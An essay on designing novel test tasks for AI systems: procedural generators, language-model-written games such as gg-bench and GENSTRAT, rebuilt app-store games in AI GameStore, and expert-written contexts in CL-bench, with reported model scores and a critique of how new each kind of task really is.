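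A better method is to list the abilities that matter and rate how much of each a task demands, as annotators did for the AI GameStore games. If nearly all the tasks rate high on planning and low on memory, the set is not varied. Ying and colleagues want some novel games to require reasoning about space and physics, and others about what another player believes or wants. They would also vary how the player learns, with no instructions in some games and a tutorial or a helpful character in others. This is useful because a model that learns well from written instructions may be poor at learning by experiment.

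Ability ratings depend on the raters and on their list of abilities. One could check the ratings by training a system on half of the tasks and testing it on the other half. If it does nearly as well as a system that practiced on the other half, the two halves probably require the same skills, even if the ratings suggest otherwise.

### Interesting

An interesting task has structure that is learnable and, in people's view, worth learning. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, offered a formula for something close to the first half of this definition. It concerns an observer that stores everything it perceives and keeps looking for regularities that let it store the same data in less space. If B is the number of bits the observer currently needs for some data, the data's interest is the rate at which B is falling:

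I = −dB/dt

Someone who records falling apples without knowing about gravity has to write down each fall in detail. Once they discover the law, a short formula replaces most of the record, and the data are interesting while the record is getting shorter. Data from a camera in a dark room can be compressed to almost nothing immediately, and white noise on a screen can't be compressed at all. Both are boring because the observer can't make progress in compressing them, even though the noise is full of surprises in the usual information-theoretic sense.

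Under the formula, interest depends on who is looking and when. A puzzle that absorbs a child for a week may not interest an adult. Testers can estimate this interest by letting people who don't know the task attempt it repeatedly and plotting their learning curve. If these people succeed completely at the first attempt, or are no better after an hour, the task probably has no structure that they can learn in that time.

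The second half of the definition is harder, because many learnable things are pointless. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that could spend forever learning to arrange silverware in slightly new positions. The paper argues that every fixed formula for interest counts some kind of trivial task as interesting, and that a language model could do better because it has been trained on so much text about what people find interesting or dull.

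Their main experiment used a simplified two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft. They mixed 15 worthwhile tasks, such as collecting wood, with 90 dull repeats, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the learner always failed. They gave the language model GPT-3 a list of the tasks the learner could already do, and it predicted which others people would find interesting. The learner still chose tasks on which its success rate was changing, but those that GPT-3 predicted to be boring got a thousandth of their usual weight.

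| How the learner chose tasks | Tasks learned | Worthwhile tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By recent progress | 55 | 9 |
| By recent progress and GPT-3's judgment | 82 | 14 |

This is a large effect, but Zhang and colleagues had decided in advance that repeats were dull, so GPT-3 mainly had to recognize repetition. The method also worked when the dull tasks were renamed duplicates, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". A language model could therefore help weed out copies, but these results don't show whether its judgments of what is interesting match people's in less obvious cases.

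*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models judged 121 board games, most of them newly invented variants of tic-tac-toe. More than 450 people rated how fair or how fun the games would be before playing them. Models that reason step by step generally matched people's ratings of fun more closely than models that answer at once, but more advanced models weren't consistently closer. When the models explained their ratings, they nearly always discussed challenge and strategy, but they mentioned novelty in only about half to three-quarters of cases.

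*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared how 63 people and 12 models rated competition mathematics problems for interest and difficulty. The models' average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's interest ratings. Ratings from one half of the people accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models predicted people's interest about as well as other people did. But difficulty accounted for at least 90% of the variation in interest ratings from models that reason at length, compared with an average of 47% for people. A designer who used such a model as a judge might therefore mistake hard problems for interesting ones.

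The study had only 18 problems, and its models were from 2025, so newer ones may judge better. Mishra and colleagues included one of the problems, "What is 28 + 13?", to catch careless raters. It is a good example of a task that fails this requirement for adults.

Human ratings still seem the safer guide. Ying and colleagues report that players gave the AI GameStore games an average of 52 out of 100 for fun, which is respectable for short games rebuilt by a language model. But fun is an imperfect measure of worth. People may enjoy a game that teaches them little, or value a skill that is tedious to learn, so testers should probably ask about both fun and worth.

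### A renamed game of tic-tac-toe

Suppose a designer writes a game called Nine Harbors. Two merchants, Indigo and Amber, take turns anchoring a ship in one of nine harbors on a three-by-three map, and the first to hold three harbors in a straight line wins. The game is technically new, because a search for copies of these rules will find nothing, but it fails the requirements to be irreducible, varied and interesting.

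Nine Harbors is not irreducible, because it is tic-tac-toe with harbors for squares and ships for marks. The known solution is also small. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) reports that a few hand-derived rules plus 80 exceptions, out of 4,520 unfinished positions, are enough never to lose. A model that can already play tic-tac-toe only has to translate the game, so the developer-aware generalization difficulty is close to 0. For the same reason, Nine Harbors counts as unseen only if testers compare wording, since comparing solutions would reveal a very close variant.

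If the designer added nine hundred more versions about planets, pizza toppings and rival bakers, a text-based measure might rate the set as diverse, but every game would require the same abilities. A player who sees through the names would also have nothing left to learn, since tic-tac-toe is "famously known to be a draw" (*God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups*, 2026).

Changing the rules alters a game more than any renaming does. If diagonals in tic-tac-toe that run off one edge and return at the opposite one also count as lines, the game can never end in a draw, and a player who relies on blocking until the board is full will lose. Changing what counts as a move can alter the game even more. Dots and Boxes, in which players draw edges and claim the squares they complete, has 4,095 unfinished positions on a two-by-two board, slightly fewer than tic-tac-toe, yet simple rules for it need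 556 exceptions. Taking an immediate win is always right in tic-tac-toe, but in Dots and Boxes it is sometimes better to leave a box that one could complete. The number of positions is therefore a poor guide to how much of an old strategy will carry over. Dots and Boxes is itself well known, so it would not qualify as an unseen game.

### Where the requirements conflict

The easiest way to get unseen tasks is to generate them at random, but most of the results are dull. For comparison with OMNI, Zhang and colleagues generated random goals in a simulated kitchen. One was to break an egg, then put a potato in the sink and slice some bread. Probably nobody had set that exact task before, but it has little purpose.

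Selecting for interest causes the opposite problem, because people tend to like tasks that resemble ones they know. Ying and colleagues recommend making novel games by changing the rules, goals or number of players in popular ones, partly because familiarity with the original gives players an intuitive starting point. Familiarity with the original also gives models a starting point.

Using a language model as the judge could make this worse, since its judgments of what is interesting are learned from the same kind of text that the tested models learned from. Faldor and colleagues used a language model both to propose tasks and to reject boring ones, and they concede that some of their tasks may resemble its training data. They found no matches in an online search, which is reassuring but can't settle the question while the training data remain secret.

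Variety can also make it harder to compare models with people. Four-dimensional navigation puzzles would broaden a task set, but people effectively cannot solve them, so there would be no human score to compare with.

Designers should set a minimum standard for how unseen and irreducible a task must be and reject any that fall below it, because a task that models have seen, or can solve by a trick, produces a misleading score however enjoyable it is. Variety and interest are matters of degree, and a somewhat dull task can still provide useful evidence. Among tasks that meet this standard, the most promising probably combine familiar pieces with rules that make the usual strategies fail, so that people can understand the task without already knowing how to solve it.

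## Generating tasks with programs and language models

Writing tasks by hand is slow, so many test designers write a program that produces them. They still have to decide what the program can vary, and everything else will be the same in every task. The simplest generators change only numbers and layouts. More open-ended ones change a game's rules, write whole games in code, or adjust the tasks to the learner.

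### Parameters and random seeds

The simplest generator is a program with settings and a random seed, a number that determines every random choice the program makes. The same settings and seed always give the same task, and a new seed nearly always gives a new one. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) used this method for Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in the style of old Atari titles. The seed determines a level's layout and artwork, and where and when objects appear. The program doesn't guarantee that every level can be won, but its makers believe more than 99% can.

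Procgen made it possible to measure how many levels an agent must train on before it plays new levels as well as old ones. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game, then tested them on other levels. Agents trained on small sets did much better on their training levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Newly generated levels can therefore reveal that an agent has memorized its training levels. But each game's rules and goal stay the same, so a new level is only a new instance of a known task.

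*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to language models. It provides more than 100 generators for text problems in fields such as algebra, logic and geometry, each with a program that checks the answers. Some settings control a problem's size, such as the length of a word or the number of points in a network. Others change its structure, such as the number of dimensions, or only its appearance, such as the names of variables. On the hard settings, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63.5% and DeepSeek-R1 59.5%. Llama 4 Maverick, the best of the models without special training in reasoning, scored 41.5%.

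Stojanovski and colleagues argue that generating problems removes worries about memorization, because no two problems are identical. Generation does prevent a model from memorizing the answers, but the model can still memorize a method. Changing a generator's structural settings can make a different method necessary, though only within limits that the generator's author foresaw. Most of the variety comes from having a hundred generators, each of which people had to devise.

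An unfamiliar subject can make even a simple generator more demanding. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, ask language models to read, repair and write the weights of other neural networks, which are the numbers a network normally learns in training. The models have little or no opportunity to run the networks, so they can't find the answer by trial and error. A difficulty level L sets the size of each task:

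v(L) = v₀ × g^L

In one task, the model must find and remove "dead" neurons, which can never become active, and v is the number of layers it has to trace. Level 1 has 3 layers and level 2 has 9, so g is 3 and v₀ is 1. Levels 3 and 4 should have 27 and 81 layers, but the test currently stops at 24, so the exponential growth ends at the third level.

The generator produces a new network from each new seed and also scrambles the positions of the weights without changing what the network computes. A model therefore can't succeed by recalling where a fault lies in a published network, but the tasks are still of the same kind.

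Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 out of 1 on all 42 tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol attempted 38 of them and scored 0.568, compared with 0.546 for Opus on the same 38. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.928 at reading weights and 0.863 at writing networks from scratch, but only 0.220 at compressing networks. Every run used the default difficulty and seed 0, so these results don't show how scores fall as L rises, or whether the ranking would hold on fresh networks.

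A generator can also vary the rules. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generates two-player card games with betting. The program randomly chooses a sequence of phases, such as betting rounds, auctions and chances to peek at a card, and then the deck, the hand sizes and the conditions under which each phase occurs. In the game generated from seed 4643, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight. A player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. A hand is worth the sum of its ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king.

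Many random combinations make poor games, so the program rejects those that last too long under random play, strongly favor one seat or contain phases that almost never happen. Only 2,000 of 12,351 seeds passed, about 16%. Shadarevian and colleagues chose 50 games from these that differed as much as possible in several measures of complexity. Twelve models then played each other in more than 40,000 matches.

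GPT-6 Astra came first, averaging 0.72 chips per game above the twelve-model average, but its lead over the next three models was too small to be certain. Llama 3.3 70B came last, at 2.56 chips below the average. In 27 games for which the team could calculate perfect play, the leading models did as well as a perfect player would expect to, so games of that size may already be too easy for them.

These games are more novel than Procgen levels because a player has to work out how unfamiliar rules interact. No model is likely to have memorized a strategy for seed 4643, though general skill at poker will help. Shadarevian and colleagues intend to measure that kind of transfer. Their ranking of models also predicted results on six other games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, better than a general ranking did. This is good evidence that the test measures more than skill at betting.

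### Games written in a description language

A game description language gives an author more freedom than a list of settings. The Video Game Description Language (VGDL) covers two-dimensional arcade games and puzzles. Each game has a rule file, divided into four blocks, and one or more level files. *Game Generation via Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhao and Liu, 2024) illustrates the blocks with a maze game in which the player must reach a goal.

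| Block | What it defines | Example from the maze |
|---|---|---|
| SpriteSet | The objects and their behavior | "avatar > MovingAvatar speed=1" makes the player's figure movable |
| LevelMapping | The characters that stand for objects | "A > avatar" puts the player wherever the level file has an A |
| InteractionSet | What happens when two objects collide | "goal avatar > killSprite" removes the goal when the player touches it |
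| TerminationSet | How the game ends | The player wins when no goals are left |

The level file is a rectangle of characters, with a W for each piece of wall. An engine turns the files into a playable game. According to *Automatic Critical Mechanic Discovery Using Playtraces in Video Games* (2019), an author only has to describe how the objects behave, what happens when they collide, and how to win or lose to write a new game. Adding a guard to the maze, for example, would take one line each for how it moves, its character on the map, what happens when it catches the player, and the condition for losing.

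The Video Game Description Language (VGDL) was developed to test programs on games they hadn't seen before. *General Video Game AI* (2018) describes a competition, first held in 2014, in which programs play VGDL games without access to the rules. *General Video Game Rule Generation* (2019) describes a track added to the competition, in which each entrant's program receives a level and writes rules for it.

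New VGDL games can differ from each other much more than new Procgen levels do, since changing one collision rule can require a new strategy. But *Planning from video game descriptions* (2021) explains that game designers choose collision effects from a fixed set. A new game is therefore usually a new combination of existing parts, and some games, such as one about persuading another player, can't be written in VGDL.

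*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapts 118 VGDL games for language models. A program translates the rules into plain English, and the model receives them with a map made of text characters and a list of possible moves. The model chooses one move, the game engine carries it out, and the model receives the new map with no record of earlier turns.

In results updated in 2026, nine models each played six of the games, with 25 attempts per game. Gemini 3 Flash did best overall, winning 96% of its attempts at Escape, 80% at Aliens and 76% at Zelda. In Boulderdash, the player must collect gems among falling rocks and moving enemies. No language model won at it, while a search program called olets won 56% of the time. Stronger language models have since appeared, so these figures are somewhat dated.

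The *GVGAI-LLM* scores come from existing games, many of them modeled on arcade or independent titles, although the paper's full title refers to "infinite games". Having language models write new games is still a plan. Hu and colleagues had already tried this on a small scale by asking older models to write the maze. The models kept writing "avatar goal > killSprite", even after the researchers explained the mistake. That line removes the player, because the command deletes whichever object comes first.

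The team then added a command that deletes the second object. Given this command, along with a description of the language and examples of games, GPT-4 wrote a correct maze in all 10 attempts. It never did so with the original command. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the experiment tested only whether a model could write a valid file for a very familiar kind of game. It did not test whether a model could invent a game worth playing.

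### Language models as authors

For the gg-bench test, Verma and colleagues gave a language model much more freedom, letting it invent games and write them in an ordinary programming language. OpenAI's o1 first wrote 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games that can be played as text. In one game, Prime Claim, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 25. Claiming a prime number adds its value to the player's score. Claiming a composite number does too, but it also gives the opponent the sum of that number's factors.

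The same model then wrote Python code for each game, with functions that list the legal moves, carry out a move and display the position. It also wrote a description of what each numbered move means. Producing all 1,000 games cost $1,162.

Many of the generated games didn't work. Verma and colleagues removed games with too many possible moves to handle, such as word games in which the number of moves grows rapidly with the number of letters. They also tested each game with random players and removed those whose code crashed. They then had GPT-4o-mini play the remaining games and discarded any that ran for more than 100 moves or an hour and a half, or that produced errors more than 20% of the time.

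A new game has no experts to play against, so the team trained an opponent for each one by self-play. Each agent played against earlier versions of itself for a million steps, and the team saved a copy every 250,000. To choose a move in a match, a trained agent plays out 100 continuations from the current position and takes the move that most often leads to a win.

The saved copies then played each other. The team kept a game only if one copy beat another more than 80% of the time, and the loser of the most one-sided pairing became the opponent for language models. This opponent can be beaten, since the winning copy did so. But picking the most one-sided pairing may let in some games in which one copy was merely lucky.

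After these steps, 126 of the 1,000 games remained. The team checked 10 by hand and found that the code matched the rules in every case, which is encouraging, though the sample is small.

In 2025, each language model played 30 matches of every game. Models that answer without extended reasoning won between 7.4% and 9.5% of their matches. Of the reasoning models, o3-mini won 31.1%, DeepSeek-R1 32.5% and o1 36.3%. An analysis of GPT-4o's failures showed that most came from being outplayed by its opponent and only a small share from illegal moves.

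These results are probably out of date. In *DiG-bench* (2026), a Gemini model beat 69 of 70 games when it received the rules and 18 when it had to discover them. This suggests that understanding written rules is now a much smaller obstacle than it was for the models of 2025. The games were designed to test discovery, however, so the result doesn't predict how well a model would play against a trained opponent.

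Verma and colleagues used a code plagiarism detector to measure how varied the games were. It scores similarity from 0 to 1, and they recorded each game's score against its closest match in the set. The median was 0.41, compared with 0.72 for the detector's own examples of plagiarized code. Some of the similarity came from standard code that every game needs. The check shows that the set isn't full of copies, but it doesn't compare the games with older ones or look for a shared strategy.

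Isolation, another of the surviving games, shows why that matters. Players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, never next to a square already claimed, and the player who leaves the other without a move wins. The first player can always win by claiming the middle square and then mirroring each of the opponent's moves on the other side of the line. Mirroring also wins many older games, so a model that can already use this strategy has little to learn from Isolation, even if nobody had written these exact rules before.

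### Tasks fitted to the learner

The generators described so far do not adjust tasks to the solver's performance. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that generates tasks and learns to solve them at the same time. Each task is an obstacle course for a simulated two-legged walker. POET keeps a growing collection of courses, each paired with its own walker.

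The system makes new courses by altering existing ones, for instance by adding gaps, stumps or rougher ground. It keeps a course if a walker seems likely to improve on it or solve it with further training. Each walker trains on its own course, but the system occasionally tries walkers on each other's courses. If a walker does better on a course than the one currently training there, it replaces that walker.

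An earlier system, which paired mazes with maze solvers, discarded any maze that none of its current solvers could complete. POET can keep a slightly harder course and train a walker until it succeeds, so it reaches difficult tasks faster.

Wang and colleagues found that POET solved courses that walkers could not learn from scratch, or even by training on ground that gradually became harder and more like the target course. Moving walkers between courses was essential, because practice on one course sometimes helped unexpectedly on another.

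POET can produce combinations of obstacles that no person specified, but every task still involves walking across terrain. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the process can continue only as long as the range of environments and the available computing allow. POET's successor, *Enhanced POET* (2020), aimed at unbounded invention and said that balancing creativity with optimization was still difficult in the original. OMNI-EPIC, Faldor and colleagues' system for inventing robot tasks, went further by using a language model to write the code for each new environment.

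POET was also a training method. In 2019, Chollet proposed a related design for testing, in which a "teacher" program would generate tasks for "student" programs. The teacher would look for tasks that were new to a particular student and challenging but solvable for that student. As the student improved, the tasks would change.

The teacher would also have to keep learning. Chollet argued that a fixed generator limits how varied and complex its tasks can become, and that a developer might work out how it operates and bypass the test. He therefore wanted the teacher to draw on an outside source of complexity, such as the real world. This seems the most promising part of the proposal, because the tasks could then include material the programmer had not supplied. But Chollet only sketched the idea, and turning real-world material into tasks with reliable answers is difficult.

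A test that fits its tasks to each student model also makes the models harder to compare, because they would face different tasks. Giving one model's tasks to another would not fully solve this, since the teacher chose them to target the first model's weaknesses.

### Training on the generator

As the CoinRun example showed, a developer who has the generator can produce unlimited practice material. A computer can run thousands of steps of Procgen's games per second, so training on even 10,000 levels is feasible. Chollet recommended that benchmarks avoid tasks for which anyone can generate new data, which would rule out most of the generators in this section if developers had access to them.

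Reasoning Gym is designed for training as well as testing. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on tasks from some of its generators and tested it on tasks from others. Training on algorithm problems raised the model's accuracy from 24% to 53% on algebra and from 1% to 23% on geometry. Training on mathematical generators raised its score on MATH, an existing set of mathematics problems, from 48.5% to 58.2%. On ARC-style puzzles, however, models trained on algebra or games did slightly worse than before training.

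Practice on a generator's tasks can teach skills that are useful elsewhere, but a score on those tasks doesn't show how much of the skill came from practice.

One defense is to withhold whole generators instead of just seeds. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 competition whose organizers created four new games for testing, in addition to the 16 public Procgen games. Entrants could practice on unlimited levels of the public games but not on the new ones. New games test learning much better than new levels of the public games would, although four games in a similar style still cover a narrow range.

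The experiments with Qwen suggest that withholding a generator from training only partly protects a test from the effects of practice. When the model trained on several generators from one field and was then tested on another from the same field, its accuracy rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra and from 0% to 3.3% in games.

Another defense is to make the range of tasks too wide for training to cover. GENSTRAT's varied rules are harder to exhaust than the levels of a single game. But a model trained on many of its games might become good at betting games in general. Although that would be a real skill, a high score would no longer show that the model can adapt to an unfamiliar kind of game.

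Even open-ended generation by a language model may not produce tasks varied enough to stop developers from training on similar ones. The 126 usable games in gg-bench cost about $9 each to write, not counting the trained opponents. At that rate, a developer could generate 10,000 usable games for about $92,000. These might not match the secret test games exactly, but they could cover most of the ideas that the same model and instructions tend to produce. Verma and colleagues can generate a new set whenever the old one leaks, but a developer who has already practiced on thousands of similar games would keep most of the advantage. Changing the kinds of task the generator can make would help more than running it again.

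### What a model can think of

A language model learns to write games from text, so its games may be familiar to other models trained on similar text. When Verma and colleagues repeated their process with the older GPT-4o, only 10 of its 1,000 games passed the filters, and eight of those were nearly identical to tic-tac-toe. The games by o1 had a much wider range of moves and ways to win, so using a weak model to write the games can limit a test.

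The filters also narrow the range of games. Number games made up 20.3% of o1's games before filtering and 36.7% afterward, while combat games fell from 31.1% to 9.4%. The team suspects that number games are easier to program correctly. If so, some of a model's original ideas may be left out of the test because the model can't yet turn them into working code.

o1 won only 36.3% of its matches against trained opponents in games it had written itself, which supports the common argument that a model can write tasks it can't solve. Inventing the rules of a game takes much less skill than playing it well, and trained opponents can find strong moves that the model never thought of. But difficulty doesn't show that a game is original, because even a familiar idea can make a hard game if the opponent is good enough.

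Verma and colleagues also expect stronger models to write harder and better games, and suggest that this may make their test "future-proof". The improvement from GPT-4o to o1 is large, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The models taking the test also improve, and may learn from much the same text as the model that writes the games. A stronger game-writing model could therefore produce games that look more original to people but are no less familiar to the models being tested.

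Random generation sometimes combines rules that neither a person nor a model would think to put together, but 84% of GENSTRAT's draws failed the checks. It might work better to have a program draw an unusual combination of rules and a language model repair it into a coherent game. People also return to favorite ideas, so several human and machine authors would probably produce a wider range of tasks than any one of them.

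### Harder without new ideas

Making a generated task harder often means making it longer. A network with 24 layers is harder to trace than one with 3, but the method of tracing it is the same. In Reasoning Gym, o3-mini's accuracy dropped by 71.9% on code problems and 33.8% on graph problems between the easy and hard settings. Stojanovski and colleagues took such drops as a sign that models may be applying templates instead of reasoning robustly.

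A simpler explanation for at least part of the drop is that longer problems give a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a 10-step problem without a mistake about 90% of the time, but a 100-step problem only about 37% of the time, even if it understands both equally well. Longer tasks are still useful because reliability over many steps matters in real work, but a low score on them doesn't necessarily mean that the model can't understand the ideas involved.

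It can help to measure different sources of difficulty separately. Shadarevian and colleagues rate each game on five sources, including the number of situations a player can face and how much the best move depends on what happens later. The gap between the best and worst models was 3.3 chips per game on the full set and 5.6 on the eight most complex games. Some of this increase came from higher stakes, but after adjusting for them the gap was still 1.35 times as large as on the full set. Dependence on later events was most closely linked to the wider gap, though the number of situations mattered too. Harder games of the same type can therefore continue to separate models, at least for a while.

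*GVGAI-LLM* shows how much difficulty can come from a level's design instead of its size. It includes two versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with the same rules and grids of similar size. A program generated the levels of one version, and people designed those of the other. Gemini 3 Flash won 68% of its attempts at the generated levels but only 4% at the human-designed ones, and o3-mini won 52% and 0%, respectively. Li and colleagues explain that the human-designed levels tend to require longer plans and more care to avoid moves that can't be undone. To find such levels, a generator could test many candidates on solvers and keep those that the usual strategies fail to solve, which would be more informative than making the board bigger.

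## Taking tasks from games, experts and current events

Every task generator is limited to what its author can imagine or its language model can produce. Test designers can get around this limit by taking tasks from people who create things for other reasons. Studios release new games every week, programmers report new bugs and contest organizers write new problems. Designers can also pay experts to write material that nobody has seen. These sources differ greatly in cost, and even a task published today may be less new than it appears.

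### Rebuilding popular games

Ying and colleagues want to test models on the games that people make for each other. Copyright restricts the use of these games in a public test, the games run on incompatible software, and many move too fast for a model that needs several seconds to choose an action. For AI GameStore, the team therefore had a language model write a simplified version of each game.

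They took the top 100 games in five categories from Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries. That makes 7,500 entries, though a popular game can appear in several countries' charts. They added 500 independent games from Steam, a store for computer games, and kept only games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash then narrowed the list to 100 by judging whether each game could be played in a few minutes, written in JavaScript and scored with a number, and whether it required specialized knowledge, as poker does.

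Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the new versions of the games from descriptions of the originals. Each new game had to use only the keyboard, allow pausing, award more points as the player progressed and offer several levels of increasing difficulty. A language model also wrote scripts that simulated key presses, and it repaired the code until the game passed.

A person then played the game and typed complaints or requests in plain English, and the language model changed the code in response. The games needed an average of 4.7 of these rounds, at about two minutes each, and producing a finished game took about 30 minutes. Team members did all of this work themselves. They estimate that a trained reviewer could get through hundreds of candidates a month, which is consistent with 30 minutes a game.

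The same method can produce variants. Two students from outside the team each played some of the games, and together they proposed a new mechanic for each of 30. In one game, the player controls a mouse that collects cheese while a cat patrols a single platform. In the variant, the cat can chase the mouse anywhere but notices only what is in its line of sight, so the player has to think about what the cat can see. Unfortunately, the experiment did not use these variants, which differ more from known games than the rebuilt versions do.

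### Seven models and 106 people

The team recruited 106 people online. Each played ten of the games, chosen at random, for 120 seconds per game, so about ten or eleven people played each one. Seven models played every game three times. The harness paused the game after each second of play and gave the model a description of the game, recent screenshots and the notes the model had written. The model replied with key presses for the next second, divided into five equal steps. Each run lasted 120 turns.

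The paper's main chart shows the best model scoring 8.5% of the human median, but an appendix lists GPT-5.2 as the best, at 8.3%. The differences among the top six models were not statistically significant. Models scored below 1% of the human median on 30% to 40% of the games, and 10% to 30% on most of the others. Many models took at least 20 minutes to play a game that people played in two minutes.

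Slow reactions explain little of this gap. On games that required little precise timing, such as puzzles, the models did about as badly as they did overall. Some failures were basic. In a puzzle about sorting colored liquids, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour one color onto another even though the game didn't allow the move. People made the same mistake but soon stopped. In a game modeled on Angry Birds, GPT-5.2 often fired away from the targets.

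Three members of the team rated each game from 0 to 5 on how much it required each of seven abilities. Their separate ratings agreed well, with a reliability of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. For each ability, the table shows the average rating, the number of games in which that ability clearly dominated, and the models' average score on those games.

| Ability | Average demand (0–5) | Games it dominates | Models' score (% of human) |
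|---|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 2.23 | 17 | 15.5 |
| Timing and coordination | 2.04 | 39 | 8.3 |
| Physical reasoning | 0.96 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Planning | 0.95 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Discovering hidden rules | 0.52 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 0.50 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Memory | 0.20 | 0 | – |

The remaining 30 games had no single dominant demand, and models averaged 4.7% on them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models struggle most with memory, planning and discovering hidden rules. The figures are consistent with this, but only a handful of games test these abilities heavily. The set is also less varied than its range of themes suggests, since more than half of the games depend mainly on eyesight or timing, probably because the filters favored games that anyone can learn in two minutes.

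The short sessions also limit the experiment. Each person played each game once, so the comparison covers only what a player can learn in 120 seconds. People and models might both improve a great deal with an hour of play. Pausing the game gives models thinking time that people don't get, although the extra time helped the models surprisingly little.

### How the result has aged

The 8.5% figure comes from models from around the end of 2025. Ying and colleagues later ran a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming. On the ten games the team has published, it scored 12.5% and used about 60% more text per game than Opus 4.5 in the original harness, which scored 5.9%.

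Both the model and the harness changed, so it is unclear which of them helped. The improvement may not be real, because the test used only ten games and the newer score lies inside the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5, which ran from 2.1% to 16.9%. Much stronger models have appeared since, and scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from below 1% to 100% during 2026, so it may no longer be true that models play casual games at a tenth of the human level.

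Ying and colleagues asked 25 people to play an adapted game and then watch a clip of the original or of an unrelated game. Participants rated the similarity of the mechanics at 86 out of 100 for the original and 17 for the unrelated game. These ratings are good evidence that the test represents the games people play, but they also show that each task is a close variant of a famous game, so most of the tasks are new only in their layouts, controls and levels. The team argues that knowing the original doesn't reveal these details, and concedes that no benchmark can rule out help from related games. The models' low scores on the test suggest that they benefited little from reading about the originals, though a developer might change that by training a model to play such games.

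### Longer games and automatic adaptation

A longer game gives players more chances to learn. Epoch AI, a research organization, tested models on Earthborne Rangers, a card game in which one playthrough of the tested portion takes people two to four hours. The models received the rulebook, a card database and a map, and played up to 30 times. Epoch told them to aim for the highest score in the last fifth of their playthroughs and encouraged them to take notes. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely improved and stayed far below the expert human baseline of 20 points out of 21.

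This tests learning more directly than two minutes of an arcade game, because it counts the score achieved after practice. But it uses only one game. Replacing it would mean finding an equally deep game, recruiting experts to set a baseline and waiting for them to master it, which is far slower than getting new short games from studios.

Agents can now do much of the adapting. *Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses existing browser games without rewriting them. A coding agent finds the variables in a game's program that record things like health or resources, and uses them to define goals and measure progress. In a mining game, for example, progress rises with each delivery of iron, and the player succeeds by buying a drill. Two other agents then attempt every task and report faults to the first. The system turned 568 games into 3,436 tasks without anyone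 writing or judging them.

The same games are also useful for training. Jiang and colleagues used 518 of them to train a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and held out the other 50. Average progress rose from 14.3% to 31.2% on the held-out games, and from 30.0% to 53.1% on an independent set of 34 browser games. Training on some human games therefore improves performance on others the model has never played. Any developer can collect browser games, so a rise in scores on this kind of test may show only that developers have started training on such games.

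*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) describes a test built on 24 games for Nintendo's Game Boy, including obscure versions modified by fans. Models have probably read much less about these versions than about the official Pokémon games. In part of the test, an agent may explore one game in a series for as long as it likes, without instructions or rewards, and then faces tasks in a different game from the same series. Making practice a stated condition of the test is better than leaving testers to guess how much took place.

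### Knowledge that experts invent

Commissioned experts can produce material that doesn't exist anywhere else. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had specialists write 500 long documents, called contexts, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The project is a collaboration between the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University. A model must learn enough from each context to do its tasks. One context sets out the complete law of an imaginary country, including past cases, and the model has to judge new cases under it. Another documents the control software of a fictional drone delivery service, and the model must turn a user's plain-language requests into valid commands.

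The experts made their material new in three ways. They invented some of it, such as the imaginary country or a new programming language. They altered real material, such as a scientific definition or a historical event, so that a model that relies on its training instead of the document will answer incorrectly. They also used specialized and recent material that training data would barely cover, such as the manual for a newly released product. The third approach gives the weakest protection, because the material is already public and developers may include it in later training data.

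Experts spent an average of 20 hours on each context, including its tasks and grading criteria. That is about 10,000 hours for the whole set and, with 3.8 tasks per context, a little over five hours per task.

GPT-5.1 did best of ten models, completing 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. The models did worst on tasks that required working out a pattern or law from data, such as measurements of electrons moving through a magnetic field, completing an average of 11.8% of them. Scores did not follow release order, since the newer GPT-5.2 scored only 18.1%.

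To check that the knowledge was new, Dou and colleagues gave a model the tasks without the contexts, and it completed fewer than 1% of them. The scoring rule weakens this evidence. A task counts as completed only if the answer meets all of its criteria, nearly 17 on average, and many of these concern the form of the answer.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, sorted all the criteria into types. Of the criteria, 55.4% test whether the answer follows a local rule about form or procedure, 22.6% test its content, and the rest are unclear. In one example, a document about event logs requires a particular warning label whenever an event number is missing. An answer that notes the missing number but omits the label is wrong. Even a model that already knew the subject perfectly would fail such a task without the document. The result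 below 1% therefore shows that models need the contexts, but not that the knowledge in them is new.

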